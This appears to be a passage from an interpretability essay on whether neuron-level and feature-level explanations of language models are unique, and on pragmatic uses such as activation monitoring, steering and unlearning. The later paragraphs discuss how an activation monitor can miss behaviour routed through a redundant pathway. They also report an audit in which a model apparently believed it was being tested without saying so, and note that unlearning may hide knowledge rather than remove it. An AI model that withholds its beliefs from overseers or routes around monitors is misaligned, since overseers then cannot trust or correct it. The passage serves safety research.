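The last result depends on the words "at once", since a neuron could contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another and still pass. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John. Two analysts with access to the same neuron may therefore describe it differently, depending on whether they study its inputs or its effect.

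High accuracy doesn't show that a description is the only good one. When tested against random text, "Colorado" and "places in the Rocky Mountains" could both predict a neuron's activity quite well. Tigges and colleagues also used a harder test, in which they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This reversed 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron that the method could have reversed. There could still be a better description, or a different one with the same score.

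The number of active neurons is another problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A particular task may need far fewer. Still, nobody can read an account with hundreds of thousands of active parts, so an analyst has to select or group them, which brings back the earlier freedom to choose between explanations.

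Choosing neurons as the parts of an explanation also doesn't determine which neurons to include. The XOR networks with dozens of perfect subcircuits were already described in terms of neurons, and Yavuz found separate groups of neurons that could each flip an answer. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these generally represent related concepts. The facts are readable, but an analyst can still choose which of these neurons to mention.

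Neurons also make up only part of the network. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects researchers to need different tools for MLPs, for attention and for the activations that pass between layers. This objection to the analogy is strong at least for MLPs, because their neurons do the computing. If the neurons turn out to be as readable as Cammarata thinks, premise 1 will apply mainly to how researchers select and label parts, and less to the parts themselves.

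### Explanations that are true together

The argument rests on the unstated assumption that the explanations compete, which is often false for networks. Two explanations can both be true when they differ only in level of detail, as with the diagram of Gao and colleagues' string-closing subcircuit and the sentence "it copies the type of the opening mark". They can also both be true when a network has two redundant pathways and each explanation describes one of them.

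Joshi and colleagues describe another case, in which a concept occupies several dimensions. Probes trained on different data may then each find a different direction that captures part of the same larger representation. Two researchers who published different "truth directions" for one model could both be right about what they had measured, and wrong only in supposing that one direction was the whole representation.

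A practical way to tell rival explanations from compatible ones is to look for an intervention for which they predict different results. By this test, "not U" and "V and not U" are rivals in the XOR network. The two thresholds for the network's graded neuron are compatible, and it would be better to report the neuron's three levels of activity.

The assumption does hold for some claims. Mahale's two statements, that a behaviour depends mainly on early layers and that the same behaviour depends mainly on late ones, cannot both be right. Where the explanations are compatible, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that a researcher may call each of them a correct explanation but none of them the complete one.

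### Uses that need less than the correct explanation

Some researchers have stopped aiming for a complete mechanism. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring progress empirically. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now focuses on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so researchers need ways to monitor their activations.

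Monitoring may not require a unique set of features. Suppose a monitor computes a score w·z from a list of feature activities z, and another dictionary gives the activities z′ = Mz, where M is an invertible matrix. A monitor with the weights w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw then returns

w′·z′ = w·z

for every input, so the choice of dictionary makes no difference to the alarm. Joshi and colleagues include this case in a list of tasks that need different degrees of identification. Classification can tolerate any such remixing. Steering needs at least the right group of directions, and editing a single piece of knowledge needs the individual direction.

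In the animal example, both dictionaries detect dogs perfectly, but deleting "dog" from the activation a + d gives different results with each. Removing the direction d leaves a, which represents an animal, while removing the rival direction (a + d)/√2 leaves the zero vector.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried neurons in several of these roles. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as trained methods. These uses don't require the selected neurons to be the only ones that would work, so the neurons serve much as a measurement model does in electrochemistry.

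Natural language autoencoders are a more ambitious tool of this type. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in text and another to rebuild the activation from that text. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, and different texts might work equally well for reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The researchers checked this with other methods, and those checks support the finding more than the reconstruction does. A claim that several methods confirm can be reliable even if the exact wording of each description is arbitrary.

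Joshi and colleagues answer the pragmatic view by asking why a monitor that succeeds on a test should also succeed elsewhere. If two internal explanations account equally well for the monitor's test results, but only one would hold in deployment, the choice between them matters. They point to probes on SAE features that failed when the data changed. A developer can reduce this risk without settling on one explanation, by testing more widely and retraining the monitor, but only for situations the developer thinks to test.

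If a model can produce the same bad behaviour through either of two redundant pathways, an accurate explanation of one is enough to steer the model towards that behaviour. But a monitor that watches only that pathway will miss the behaviour when it comes through the other. Monitoring may therefore need a more complete explanation than a faithfulness test provides, though not necessarily a unique one.

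Sometimes a decision depends on which of two explanations is right. Developers use "unlearning" methods to make a model fail questions about, for example, cyberattacks. A low score could equally mean that the model has lost the knowledge or that it is withholding it. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge, and examining neurons helped to show how. A developer who plans to publish the weights needs to know whether the knowledge is still there, but doesn't need the one correct account of how the model stores it.
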